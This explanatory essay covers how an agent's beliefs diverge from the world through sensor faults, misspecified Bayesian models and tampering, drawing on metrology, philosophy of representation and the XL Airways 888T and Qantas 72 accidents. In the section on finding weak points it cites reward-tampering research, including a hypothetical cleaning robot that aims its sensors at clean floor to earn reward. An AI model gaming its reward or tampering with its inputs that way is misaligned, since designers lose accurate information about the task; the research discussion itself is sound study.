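# How an agent's picture of the world comes to differ from the world: sensor errors, wrong models and tampering

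## What makes up an agent's picture of the world, and where can it fail?

In engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is broadly anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it: a person, a thermostat, a hospital, a computer program. An agent acts on its *picture* of the facts, not on the facts themselves. This picture consists of the information it gets from sensors and informants, the probabilities it assigns on that basis, and whatever it has stored for later. The picture can come to differ from the facts because a sensor gives a wrong reading, because the agent misinterprets accurate readings, or because something alters the readings, records or internal states directly, rather than by changing the facts. Metrologists, philosophers of mind and AI researchers have all studied parts of this problem, mostly using different terms, so it helps to define one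 set of terms first.

### The chain from the world to the action

Six symbols cover the route from a fact to what the agent does about it:

- *s*, the world state: what is actually the case, whether or not the agent can observe it
- *o*, the reading: what a sensor or informant delivers at a given moment
- *m*, the model: the agent's assumptions about how the world changes and how readings depend on it
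- *b*, the belief: the probabilities the agent assigns to world states after applying *m* to its readings
- *d*, the record: anything stored for later use, such as a memory, a log entry or a database row
- *a*, the action

In the simplest case the order is *s* → *o* → *b* → *d* → *a*, with *m* governing the step from reading to belief. The record also feeds back into later beliefs, and the action changes the world state, so the chain is a loop. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives equations for much the same loop. The next state depends on the last state, the action and chance. The agent's perception depends on the current state and chance. The action depends on the agent's decision rule and on its past actions and perceptions. The difficulty is that the state is not an input to the action.

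An operator, for example, might have to keep the water in a tank below its rim, at 200 cm. A gauge shows the level in centimetres with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two in three readings fall within 4 cm of the true level. The operator also has a model in which water enters through a pipe and leaves through the open drain at given hourly rates, and the level changes by the difference. Each shift records its readings in a logbook for the next. Here *s* is the actual level and anything else that matters (such as whether weed has blocked the drain), *o* is the gauge reading, *d* is the log entry and *a* is the drain valve setting.

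Bayes' rule is the standard account of how *o* should change *b*:

P(*s* | *o*) = P(*o* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*o*)

The operator starts with how probable each level seemed before the reading, multiplies that by how probable the reading would be if the tank were at that level, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two levels were possible, 180 cm and 188 cm, and the operator thought them equally likely. The gauge shows 188. With a 4 cm error, that reading is about 7.4 times as probable if the level is 188 as if it is 180, so the probability of 188 rises from 50% to roughly 88%. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the all-or-nothing version of this procedure, which begins with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that the observed facts contradict. A reading from a noisy gauge rarely rules out any level, but it changes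 how probable each one is.

The rule takes both P(*o* | *s*) and P(*s*) from the model *m*. P(*o* | *s*) is the assumption about how the gauge behaves. P(*s*) gives the starting probabilities, which the operator gets by adjusting the previous belief for the inflow and outflow that the model predicts. The rule can only shift probability among the possibilities that *m* includes, so if the operator's model leaves out blocked drains, no reading will make a blocked drain more probable.

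The last quantity to define is the *residual*, the difference between a reading and the model's prediction of it. If the model predicts a level of 184 cm from the flows and the gauge shows 187, the residual is +3 cm. The agent can compute the residual but not the gauge's true error, which is *o* minus the real level, because it never has the real level. When gauge and model are both sound, residuals scatter around zero. If they stop doing so, something is wrong, but the agent cannot tell from the residual alone whether the fault is in the gauge or the model, because the residual only compares two parts of its own picture.

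### Three breaks in the chain

On Monday the gauge's float catches on its rod. The water rises but the dial stays at 150 cm, and the operator, reasoning correctly from that figure, leaves the drain shut. On Tuesday the float moves freely, but weed has half blocked the drain. The operator takes an accurate reading in the evening, opens the valve, assumes the usual outflow and goes home believing the level will fall all night, but it rises. On Wednesday the gauge and the drain both work, but someone changes a log entry from 188 to 158 to avoid explaining a near-overflow. The morning shift reads the log and sees no reason to hurry.

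Monday's trouble is an *instrument failure*, a break in the link from *s* to *o*. The reading differs from what the sensor should report because of an error or fault, not tampering. Examples include random noise, slow drift and a stuck sensor. Tuesday's is a *model failure*, a break in the link from *o* to *b*. The readings are as they should be, but the model leads the agent to false conclusions. Wednesday's is *manipulation*, in which a process that bypasses the fact sets a reading, record or internal state that should track it. The ordinary links may all still work, but the chain now has an additional input.

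Many formal theories of agents assume that the world can affect an agent only through its observations. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can rearrange his brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. A real operator, gauge or computer is in Emmy's position. Everitt and Hutter add a line to their equations that lets the world state and the agent's last action change the agent's decision rule directly, without an observation. Their example is damage to the agent's internals.

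None of this is the same as ignorance. An operator with no gauge at all, who thinks the level could be anywhere from 100 to 190 cm, knows very little, but if the water does stand somewhere in that range there is nothing false in the belief. The picture is incomplete. (It may still be an expensive picture to act on. Ignorance floods tanks too.)

The gauge's ordinary error is a borderline case. If the water stands at 184 cm and the gauge shows 187, the 3 cm difference is strictly a small instrument failure. The resulting belief can still be sound, because a model that includes the 4 cm error spreads probability on both sides of 187, and 184 lies well inside that spread. An operator who treats 187 as exact forms a false belief from the same reading. In that case the larger fault is in the model, which omits the gauge's known error.

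### Questions for finding the weak points

Everitt and Hutter offer a procedure for finding such faults before they happen. They developed it for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They wanted to find ways such a program might come to pursue something its designers did not want. The procedure starts with a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are the parts of the system and whose arrows show what influences what. If the agent is part of its environment, the graph also includes the agent's own components. The next step is to ask two questions about each node. For a signal or a state, the questions are whether it can mislead and whether the agent's actions or other causes can improperly alter it. For a function, which is anything that turns inputs into outputs, they are whether its designer could have misspecified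 it or something could mislead it, and whether the agent's actions or other causes can modify it.

The questions themselves do not mention reward, so they carry over to the tank without trouble.

| Part | How it can be wrong as it stands | What could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading *o* (signal) | It shows the level at one wall while waves cross the tank | Someone clamps the needle |
| Gauge mechanism (function from *s* to *o*) | The maker put the zero mark in the wrong place | Someone moves the scale |
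| Flow model *m* (function from *o* to *b*) | It assumes a clear drain | Someone swaps the flow chart for a false one |
| Log entry *d* (signal) | It is six hours old | Someone rewrites it overnight |

The right-hand column lists manipulations. In the middle column, a misspecified gauge mechanism is an instrument failure and a misspecified flow model is a model failure. Signals that mislead without anyone having altered them are less obvious to classify. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing dirt, so it points its sensors at the clean part of the room. Each of its readings is accurate, but its picture is incomplete. The picture becomes false only if the robot's model treats the visible part of the floor as the whole floor. Likewise, the wave and the stale log entry do harm when the operator's model treats them as the current level of the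 entire tank.

The method is limited by its assumption of a single objective clock and clearly marked channels for observation and action. Its inventors warn that subtle errors can arise if the agent draws those boundaries differently from its designer, and they acknowledge that most of their illustrations are hypothetical. The questions can help identify possible failures but not how likely each one is, so a long list of worries about a tank is not enough reason to distrust it. Everitt and Hutter have since replaced the report with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which is narrower and covers when an agent gains by interfering with its own reward and how to design one that does not.

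### Cases near the borders

The three definitions easily classify the float, the weed and the altered log entry. Other cases are harder, and the most common is probably a wrong calibration constant. Suppose the gauge senses the pressure at the bottom of the tank and multiplies it by a constant to get centimetres, and the constant is 5% too large. An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine describes calibration as the process that turns a sensor into a measuring instrument by relating its internal positions to values on a public scale. On that description, the constant is part of the gauge and the error is an instrument failure. The philosopher Eran Tal's *Calibration* (2017) instead treats calibration as the modelling of a measurement process. His *The Epistemology of Measurement* argues that to measure a quantity is to estimate a parameter in an idealized model, using theoretical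 and statistical assumptions to infer an outcome from the instrument's final state. If that is right, every measurement involves a model and a wrong constant is a wrong assumption.

Both descriptions seem correct, and the label depends on where the agent begins. If the gauge does the multiplication and displays centimetres, its reading is wrong and the instrument has failed. If the gauge displays raw pressure and the operator does the multiplication from a chart, the reading is correct and the operator's model is wrong. The final number is the same in both cases, but the label shows whether to repair the gauge or correct the chart.

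Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the logbook is a computer file, and a cosmic ray (a high-energy particle from space) strikes the memory chip and flips one binary digit. The entry 188 is 10111100 in binary, and flipping the third digit makes it 10011100, which is 156. This meets the definition of manipulation because the water level had no part in producing the new value. Everitt and Hutter also cover this case, since they ask about alteration by the agent's actions "or other causes".

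One could fairly object that calling a particle strike manipulation stretches the word, and that an engineer would call it a hardware fault. The objection is stronger if the particle hits the gauge's own electronics before the reading reaches the operator. A workable rule is to count accidents inside the sensor as instrument failures, accidents to anything already delivered or stored as manipulation, and deliberate interference as manipulation wherever it happens. The line between the two sorts of accident is a convention. The difference between a particle and a person is more substantial, because a person would choose a plausible false reading, such as 158 in place of 188, while a particle is just as likely to produce an absurd one that the morning shift would notice.

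Definitions handle staged scenes worst. For example, a camera might replace the gauge and watch a glass tube on the side of the tank, and someone might tape a photograph of a half-full tube in front of the lens. The camera still delivers an accurate image of what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues discuss this possibility and conclude that designers should examine how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, because its relation to the full state of the world has not changed. Some variation in that narrower relation is harmless, such as when the camera turns, but they call it tampering once an agent pushes the relation beyond the range the designers intended.

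They also give a loose test for the relation, which is changing the feature that matters and seeing what happens to the input. If the water rises by 20 cm, a sensor with a wrong calibration constant still responds, but its reading rises by 21 cm. With the photograph in place, the reading doesn't change at all, so it no longer depends on the level. This is manipulation, because someone broke that link without acting through the water level. The test isn't enough to identify manipulation, since a stuck float fails it too, and one still has to ask what broke the link. The test also shows that one kind of staging leaves the link intact. If the operator drains the tank an hour before the inspector arrives, the inspector's reading is true. If the inspector then concludes that the tank is always that low, the mistake is in the inspector's model of how operators behave.

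### What makes a state false and not just different

Calling a picture false assumes that there is a world state to compare it with, and that the picture ought to match it. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the first assumption. It argues that judging beliefs by their correspondence to reality means assuming a reality before one has any test of truth, and that calling a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience requires fewer assumptions. A commenter replies with a toy universe, a finite grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. At every step there is a complete list of which cells are on, even though no creature living in the grid could observe or remember all of it. The essay's author answers that any such list is something an inhabitant has inferred from inside, and warns against relying on it too heavily.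 That is sensible advice about confidence, but it does not remove the need for *s*. The water is at 188 even if nothing in the morning shift's experience contradicts the entry of 158 until somebody looks at the gauge.

An agent's picture of the world is supposed to match the world, and that requirement needs explaining. A fuel gauge is wrong if it doesn't match the level in the tank, but no one calls a nearby puddle mistaken because its depth differs from that level. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential account of the difference in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984). He defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate the condition of something else through its various states. His examples include a tachometer, a doorbell and a fuel gauge. The fuel gauge's topic is the petrol in the tank, and its comment is what it indicates about the petrol, for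 instance that the tank is almost empty.

The notion of function makes error possible, because indicating, in Dretske's sense, cannot go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that one event indicates a state of affairs only if that state of affairs holds and, given the right background conditions, the event guarantees it. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors press doorbells, but not where animals press them too. A thing can, however, have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart fails to pump. The stuck float no longer indicates the water level but still has the function of doing so, which is why its reading of 150 cm is false and the puddle is not.

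It follows that one cannot tell whether the device's state is false by inspecting the device. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) gives the example of an American drinks machine whose coin detector enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. If the machine is moved to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins are indistinguishable from quarters by any standard vending machine, the detector enters the same physical state when it accepts one of those. This would have been an error in the United States, but once the local franchise holder has chosen the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is a correct detection, and accepting an American quarter is the error. Dennett claims that the same is true of human minds. Dretske and others deny this, though they agree with him about gauges and coin detectors.

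The designer or user fixes an artefact's function, but for animals, theories of this family rely on evolution or learning, which may not fix it precisely enough. Dretske's example is ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets, which lead them down along the earth's magnetic field into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The photograph in front of the camera raises the same problem, though there one can ask the person who installed the camera what it is for. Dretske's answer, in 1986, was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant fact, so that its internal state could not be about any fixed set of nearby signals. Philosophers still dispute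 whether that works.

In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) raises a similar doubt about Dretske's later theory of belief. A rat learns to press a bar for food when a light comes on, and some state inside the rat acquires a function. Stich has no idea how to decide whether that function is to indicate that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch, or that pressing the bar will bring food. It may therefore be unclear whether the state misrepresents anything.

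A further objection concerns states that are wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that objects might turn out to have no colours, so that everyone's colour experience has always been mistaken, and argues that theories like Dretske's have difficulty allowing for this. *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2014) replies that function-based theories can accommodate most such cases and that the rest are not a problem for them. Whoever is right about colour, the tank example still works. A gauge that has read 5 cm too high since it was installed has never indicated the level correctly, and its readings are false because its maker built it to show the level.

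## How do sensors misreport the world?

A gauge that always reads 5 cm too high needs a different remedy from one whose readings scatter by 4 cm around the true level. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of the scatter, but it does not correct the constant 5 cm error and can make an operator less likely to suspect it. Engineers also calibrate sensors and install several instead of one, and each method removes only some errors.

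### The metrologists' definitions

Metrology is the science of measurement, and its standard dictionary is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, maintains it. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* is the online version of the third edition. In slightly simplified wording, the terms that matter here are:

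- *Measurement error*: the measured value minus a reference value
- *Random error*: the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement
- *Systematic error*: the part that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement
- *Bias*: an estimate of the systematic error
- *Influence quantity*: something other than the measured quantity that changes how the instrument's indication relates to the result, such as the temperature of a metal gauge rod
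- *Instrumental drift*: a continuous or stepwise change over time in what an instrument indicates, due to changes in the instrument's own properties

Engineers often use "bias" for the systematic error itself rather than for an estimate of it. This is harmless as long as one remembers that the operator only ever has the estimate.

A note to JCGM's entry for *instrumental drift* excludes changes that come from the measured quantity or from a recognised influence quantity. A gauge that reads high every hot afternoon because its rod expands is therefore not drifting. The operator can correct for the heat with a thermometer and a table, but correcting for drift requires comparing the gauge again with something more reliable.

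A fourth edition of the VIM is close but does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided in January to send the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote. The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July. The draft defines error, accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values, with true values as a special case. This suits the tank operator, who never knows the true level but can lower a steel tape into the water and use its reading as a reference value.

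### An equation for the reading

A simple equation covers most sensor faults:

*o*(*t*) = *k* × *s*(*t*) + *c*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *o*(*t*) is the reading at time *t*, and *s*(*t*) is the part of the world state that the sensor should report, in this case the water level. The gain *k* is how much the reading changes when the level changes by 1 cm. The offset *c*(*t*) is added to every reading and may change with time. The noise *e*(*t*) averages zero. A perfect gauge has a gain of 1, no offset and no noise.

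| Fault | What changes in the equation | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | *e* differs from reading to reading | At 184 cm, about two readings in three fall between 180 and 188 |
| Bias | *c* is not 0, or *k* is not 1 | With an offset of 5 cm, a level of 184 reads 189 on average |
| Drift | *c* or *k* changes over time | The offset grows by 0.5 cm a month and reaches 5 cm after ten months |
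| Stuck output | *k* and *e* become 0, and *c* stays at the last value | The dial shows 150 whatever the water does |
| Saturation | The equation holds only up to the end of the scale | The scale ends at 190, so 191 and 199 both read 190 |
| Delay | *s*(*t*) becomes an earlier value of *s* | Water rises 6 cm an hour and the reading is two hours old, so it is 12 cm too low |

Some of these faults are invisible under certain conditions. Delay causes no error while the level is steady, and saturation causes none while the water is low. A stuck gauge is correct whenever the level passes through the stuck value. An offset and a gain error can't be told apart from readings at a single level. If the water stands at 100 cm, a gauge with a 5 cm offset and a gauge with a gain of 1.05 both read 105. At 180 cm, the first reads 185 and the second reads 189.

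A saturated reading still contains some information. If a gauge can read no higher than 190, a reading of 190 means "190 or more". If the rim is at 200, an operator who takes the reading to mean exactly 190 will underestimate the danger of a flood.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the water stands at 184 cm and the gauge has its usual random error of 4 cm, plus a constant offset of 5 cm that the operator does not know about. The operator takes 16 readings in quick succession and averages them. If the random errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, so the sum has a variance of 16 × 4² = 256 and a standard deviation of 16 cm. Dividing the sum by 16 to get the average reduces the standard deviation to 1 cm. In general, averaging *N* independent readings divides the random error by √*N*.

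The offset is in all 16 readings. The sum therefore contains 80 cm of it, and the average contains 5 cm, exactly as before.

Taking 16 readings instead of one raises the operator's confidence much more than it improves accuracy. Suppose the operator quotes a range of two standard deviations on either side of the result. With one reading, the range is 16 cm wide and contains the true level about 77% of the time despite the offset. With 16 readings, the range is 4 cm wide, typically 187 to 191, and contains the true level about once in 740 attempts. The typical total error (the root mean square) falls only from 6.4 cm to 5.1 cm, while the uncertainty the operator reports (one standard deviation) falls from 4 cm to 1 cm.

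Metrologists disagree about how to define that reported uncertainty. JCGM considered redefining measurement uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" (the measurand is the quantity one intends to measure). At a webinar in July 2025, two-thirds of about 450 respondents favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification. The draft fourth edition keeps the older, mathematical definition. Under either definition, the operator's 1 cm is too small, because it describes the scatter of the readings and leaves out the possibility that they are all wrong in the same direction.

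The rule about √*N* also depends on independence. Suppose that any two readings have errors with correlation ρ, a number that is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The random error of the average is then

4 cm × √[(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*]

If the errors in any two readings have a correlation of ρ = 0.25, averaging 16 readings reduces the error to about 2.2 cm, instead of the 1 cm expected with independent errors, and no number of readings will get it below 2 cm. Slow waves could cause this correlation, because readings taken a few seconds apart might all measure the same crest.

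Spacing the readings out reduces the error from waves but makes the average lag further behind the current level. If the water rises 6 cm an hour and the operator takes one reading a minute, the average of 16 readings gives the level seven and a half minutes before the last one, so it is 0.75 cm too low. With hourly readings, it would be 45 cm too low.

### Calibration and why it expires

Averaging cannot remove an offset, so the operator has to calibrate the gauge by comparing it with a separate measurement. In the tank, the operator could measure two different levels with a good steel tape and average many gauge readings at each. Suppose the gauge averages 110 cm when the tape shows 100 cm, and 194 cm when the tape shows 180 cm. The reading rises 84 cm when the level rises 80 cm, so the gain is 84/80 = 1.05. The offset is 110 − 1.05 × 100 = 5 cm. From then on, the operator subtracts 5 cm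 from each reading and divides the result by 1.05.

The tape could be wrong too. Its manufacturer may have compared it with a laboratory's reference tape, which the laboratory had compared with a standard at a national metrology institute. The institute realises the metre from its definition in the International System of Units (SI). In the VIM, a result with a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons is *metrologically traceable*. A handbook from EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, explains how such chains link any measurement to any other in the world through the SI.

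Every link in a calibration chain adds uncertainty. If the laboratory's comparison contributes 0.1 cm and the operator's own comparison contributes 1 cm, and the two are independent, the total is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005 cm. A more precise laboratory comparison would barely reduce that total. Traceability also doesn't rule out mistakes. If the manufacturer misprints a batch of tapes, every gauge that operators calibrate with them will be wrong in the same way.

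A calibration describes the gauge on the day of the comparison. How long it remains useful depends on the gauge's stability, which JCGM's *stability of a measuring instrument* defines as keeping its metrological properties constant over time. One can express stability as the time a property takes to change by a stated amount, or as the change over a stated time. If the offset drifts by 0.5 cm a month and the operator can tolerate 2 cm, the calibration is good for four months. In practice nobody knows the future drift rate, so an expiry date is a forecast based on how similar gauges have behaved, and it no longer applies if someone drops the gauge.

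### Voting, and the causes that defeat it

Calibration finds faults that develop slowly, but it does little to protect against a gauge that breaks suddenly between calibrations. The usual protection against sudden faults is redundancy, which means installing several sensors for the same quantity. With three gauges, the operator can use the median, or middle value. If they show 184, 186 and 150, the broken gauge hardly affects the median, which is 184, but it pulls the average down to about 173.

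Suppose each of the three gauges has a 1% chance of being badly wrong on a given day, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. The actual risk is lower, because if two faulty gauges err in opposite directions, the correct reading is still in the middle.

Now suppose that each gauge still has a 1% chance of failure, but a tenth of that chance comes from one shared cause, such as a hard frost, that breaks all three together. The shared cause alone has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Adding the remaining independent failures brings the total to about 1 in 800, more than four times the earlier figure. Two further gauges of the same kind would reduce it only to about 1 in 1,000, because frost would break those as well. This is a *common-cause failure*, and it limits voting much as correlated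 errors limit averaging. The obvious remedy is a sensor that works on a different principle, so that the same event is less likely to disable it. (Someone who deliberately falsifies two of the three gauges also wins the vote, but that is manipulation and needs other defences.)

### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew were checking its systems first. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its report in 2010, and Albright (2016) reproduces long extracts from it. BEA investigators David and Sartorius also describe the case in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

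The accident began with the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The A320 measures it with three small vanes on the fuselage, and its computers normally use the readings to stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the vanes. Water got inside sensors 1 and 2 and froze while the aircraft cruised at about 32,000 feet. Within two minutes both had stopped moving, sensor 1 at 4.2° and sensor 2 at 3.8° (an article by the Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7°). Both values were normal for cruising, so the readings were still roughly right at that moment. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the two sensors had stopped at nearly the same time and angle.

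The usual explanation is that the computers rejected any sensor that differed too much from the other two, and so discarded sensor 3, the only one still working correctly. The BEA's findings fit this explanation. The blockage disabled the stall protections, but the stall warning later sounded at close to the right angle, which shows that sensor 3 was working and that its reading reached the warning system, although it did not activate the protections.

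The crew then decided to check those same protections by slowing down until they activated. The cockpit display also misled them, because the computers derived its protection speeds from the angle of attack. With the measured angle frozen, those speeds came out too low and fell in proportion to the airspeed, so the aircraft could keep slowing without reaching them. At 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, the stall warning sounded. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The aircraft's violent movements then made its airspeed readings diverge. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a mode without automatic trim, nobody trimmed the aircraft by hand, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

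The crash could have been avoided despite the ice. Airbus's manual for customer acceptance flights set the low-speed check at 14,000 feet, but this crew, who had no specific training for such flights, improvised it at about 4,000 feet. They also missed a clue when a message to check the aircraft's weight appeared. It appeared because two computers' estimates of the weight disagreed. One estimate used the angle of attack, which the frozen vanes measured. The other used the take-off weight and the fuel burned, so the ice could not affect it.

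The accident supports the rule that designers should count the separate causes that could disable a set of sensors, since three sensors exposed to the same hose may be little better than one. Anyone testing a safeguard should assume that it might not work. The Airbus manual already required crews to anticipate a malfunction of the system under test and to decide beforehand how to stop the check.

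Something similar happened to an Airbus A321 near Pamplona in 2014, when two sensors stuck during the climb. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, the computers rejected the correct third sensor because they were programmed to accept two similar values. This time the stuck readings were 4.5°, above the 4.2° limit that applied at the aircraft's speed, so the protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The crew regained control and landed safely. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, later issued its *Navigation* directive, which ordered airlines to replace sensors across the A320 family.

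### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, a single faulty unit caused an accident on a larger Airbus, Qantas Flight 72, even though the other two units were working normally. The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reconstructs the fault in detail.

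The A330 has three units that process flight data, including angle of attack, and send it to the flight control computers. Unit 1 began to produce brief false values, or spikes, and marked them as valid. Its processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The altitude at the time, 37,012 feet, becomes 50.625° if a computer decodes the same digits as an angle of attack. Investigators thought a high-energy particle might have triggered the fault, but they did not have enough evidence to decide. Whatever the trigger, this was an instrument failure, because the error arose inside the unit before it delivered the reading.

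For most quantities the flight computers used the median of the three units. Angle of attack was an exception, for a sensible reason. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, so if the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1 on the left. To avoid that common-cause failure, the designers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and added a filter to catch bad values. On Flight 72 the filter let a spike through in the following way:

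1. A first spike from unit 1 differed greatly from the median. The computer stopped using current values and held the last good one, 2.3°, for 1.2 seconds.
2. A separate check would have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight if its value had stayed wrong for more than one second. The spike was shorter than that.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing either with the median and without limiting how fast the value could change.
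4. A second spike was present at exactly that moment. The average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°, and the computer used it.

Two automatic protections responded to a false angle-of-attack reading that indicated an imminent stall. Together they moved the elevators by 10°, pushing the nose down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. According to the ATSB, the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely, and lost about 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and the first drop threw almost everyone not wearing a belt against the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

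A plain median would have been about 2.3° throughout, since the other two units were correct. That doesn't mean the designers should have used one, because the sideways-flight problem was real. Their design protected against two sensors erring together, but in a narrow set of circumstances it let a single sensor do damage. They had also considered the case in which two sensors go wrong by similar amounts and override the third, and had judged it "extremely improbable". That judgement was about the A330 and its sister model, the A340, but an ordinary maintenance mistake soon produced the same pattern on an A320, when two of its vanes froze.

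Peer reviews, safety assessments and simulations had all missed the gap. The ATSB concluded that the design process had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Designers should test a filter against repeated faults at the worst possible intervals. They should also recheck a source before using it again, because a timer running out is not evidence that the source has recovered.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the gap in the filter led to a pitch-down, a rate within the certification limit for an event of that severity. Airbus still redesigned the algorithm, and according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, incorrect data from any one unit can no longer affect it.

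## What happens when accurate readings meet a wrong model?

An operator can have a well-calibrated instrument, read it correctly, apply Bayes' rule without error and still become almost certain of something false. The cause is a *misspecified* model, which includes no possibility that matches the process producing the readings. An operator who gives the truth a starting probability of one in a thousand can recover with enough readings, but no number of readings can lead the operator to the truth if the model leaves it out.

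Most models in use are wrong to some degree. The operator's flow chart, for example, ignores evaporation. It therefore matters what an agent ends up believing when none of its available hypotheses is true.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence and Berk's theorem

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If *P* is the process that really produces the readings and *Q* is a hypothesis about it, the divergence is

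D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over every possible reading *x* and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if *Q* gives every reading its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *Q* rules out a reading that can occur. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes the result.

This measure follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent compares two hypotheses, *A* and *B*. Each reading *x* multiplies the odds of *A* against *B* by *A*(*x*)/*B*(*x*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many independent readings the average term in that sum approaches D(*P*‖*B*) − D(*P*‖*A*). After *n* readings, the odds in favour of *A* have typically grown by a factor of about

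exp{*n* × [D(*P*‖*B*) − D(*P*‖*A*)]}

If model *A* fits the readings even slightly better than model *B*, the odds of *A* over *B* grow exponentially as readings accumulate. The growth rate depends only on the difference between the two models' divergences from the true distribution, so the odds can come to favor *A* heavily even if *A* fits very badly.

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule ends up with all its probability on the hypotheses that diverge least from the true process, however large that divergence is. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe.

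The closest hypothesis in this sense need not be the numerically closest. Suppose the tank overflows on 2% of days, and the operator's model allows only a rate of 0.01% or 13%. The divergences are about 0.086 and 0.079, so the operator eventually settles on 13%, although 0.01% is much nearer to 2%. The measure heavily penalises a hypothesis that treats something as nearly impossible when it keeps happening. Here the operator ends up overestimating the risk, which is the safer error, but Bayes' rule takes no account of which errors do more harm.

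### A fair coin outside the model

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin, and its model allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6, which it considers equally likely at the start. It sees every toss correctly. The divergence of the 0.6 hypothesis is

½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

and the same calculation for 0.3 gives about 0.087. Both hypotheses are false, but 0.6 fits better by about 0.067 per toss.

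Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. One head and one tail therefore multiply the odds by 8/7, and 50 of each multiply them by (8/7)⁵⁰, which is about 794. After 100 tosses the typical odds are near 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6, so the agent assigns a probability of 99.9% to a false hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses the odds are around 10²⁹ to 1. The agent would pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and at that price it would lose $10 on average each time.

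The odds vary widely from run to run around the 800 to 1 figure. With 45 heads in 100 tosses, they are only about 1.5 to 1, and roughly one run in seven produces 44 heads or fewer and so favours 0.3. With 1,000 tosses, fewer than one run in 2,000 favours 0.3. More data therefore makes the agent more reliably certain of 0.6, but never moves any probability to 0.5.

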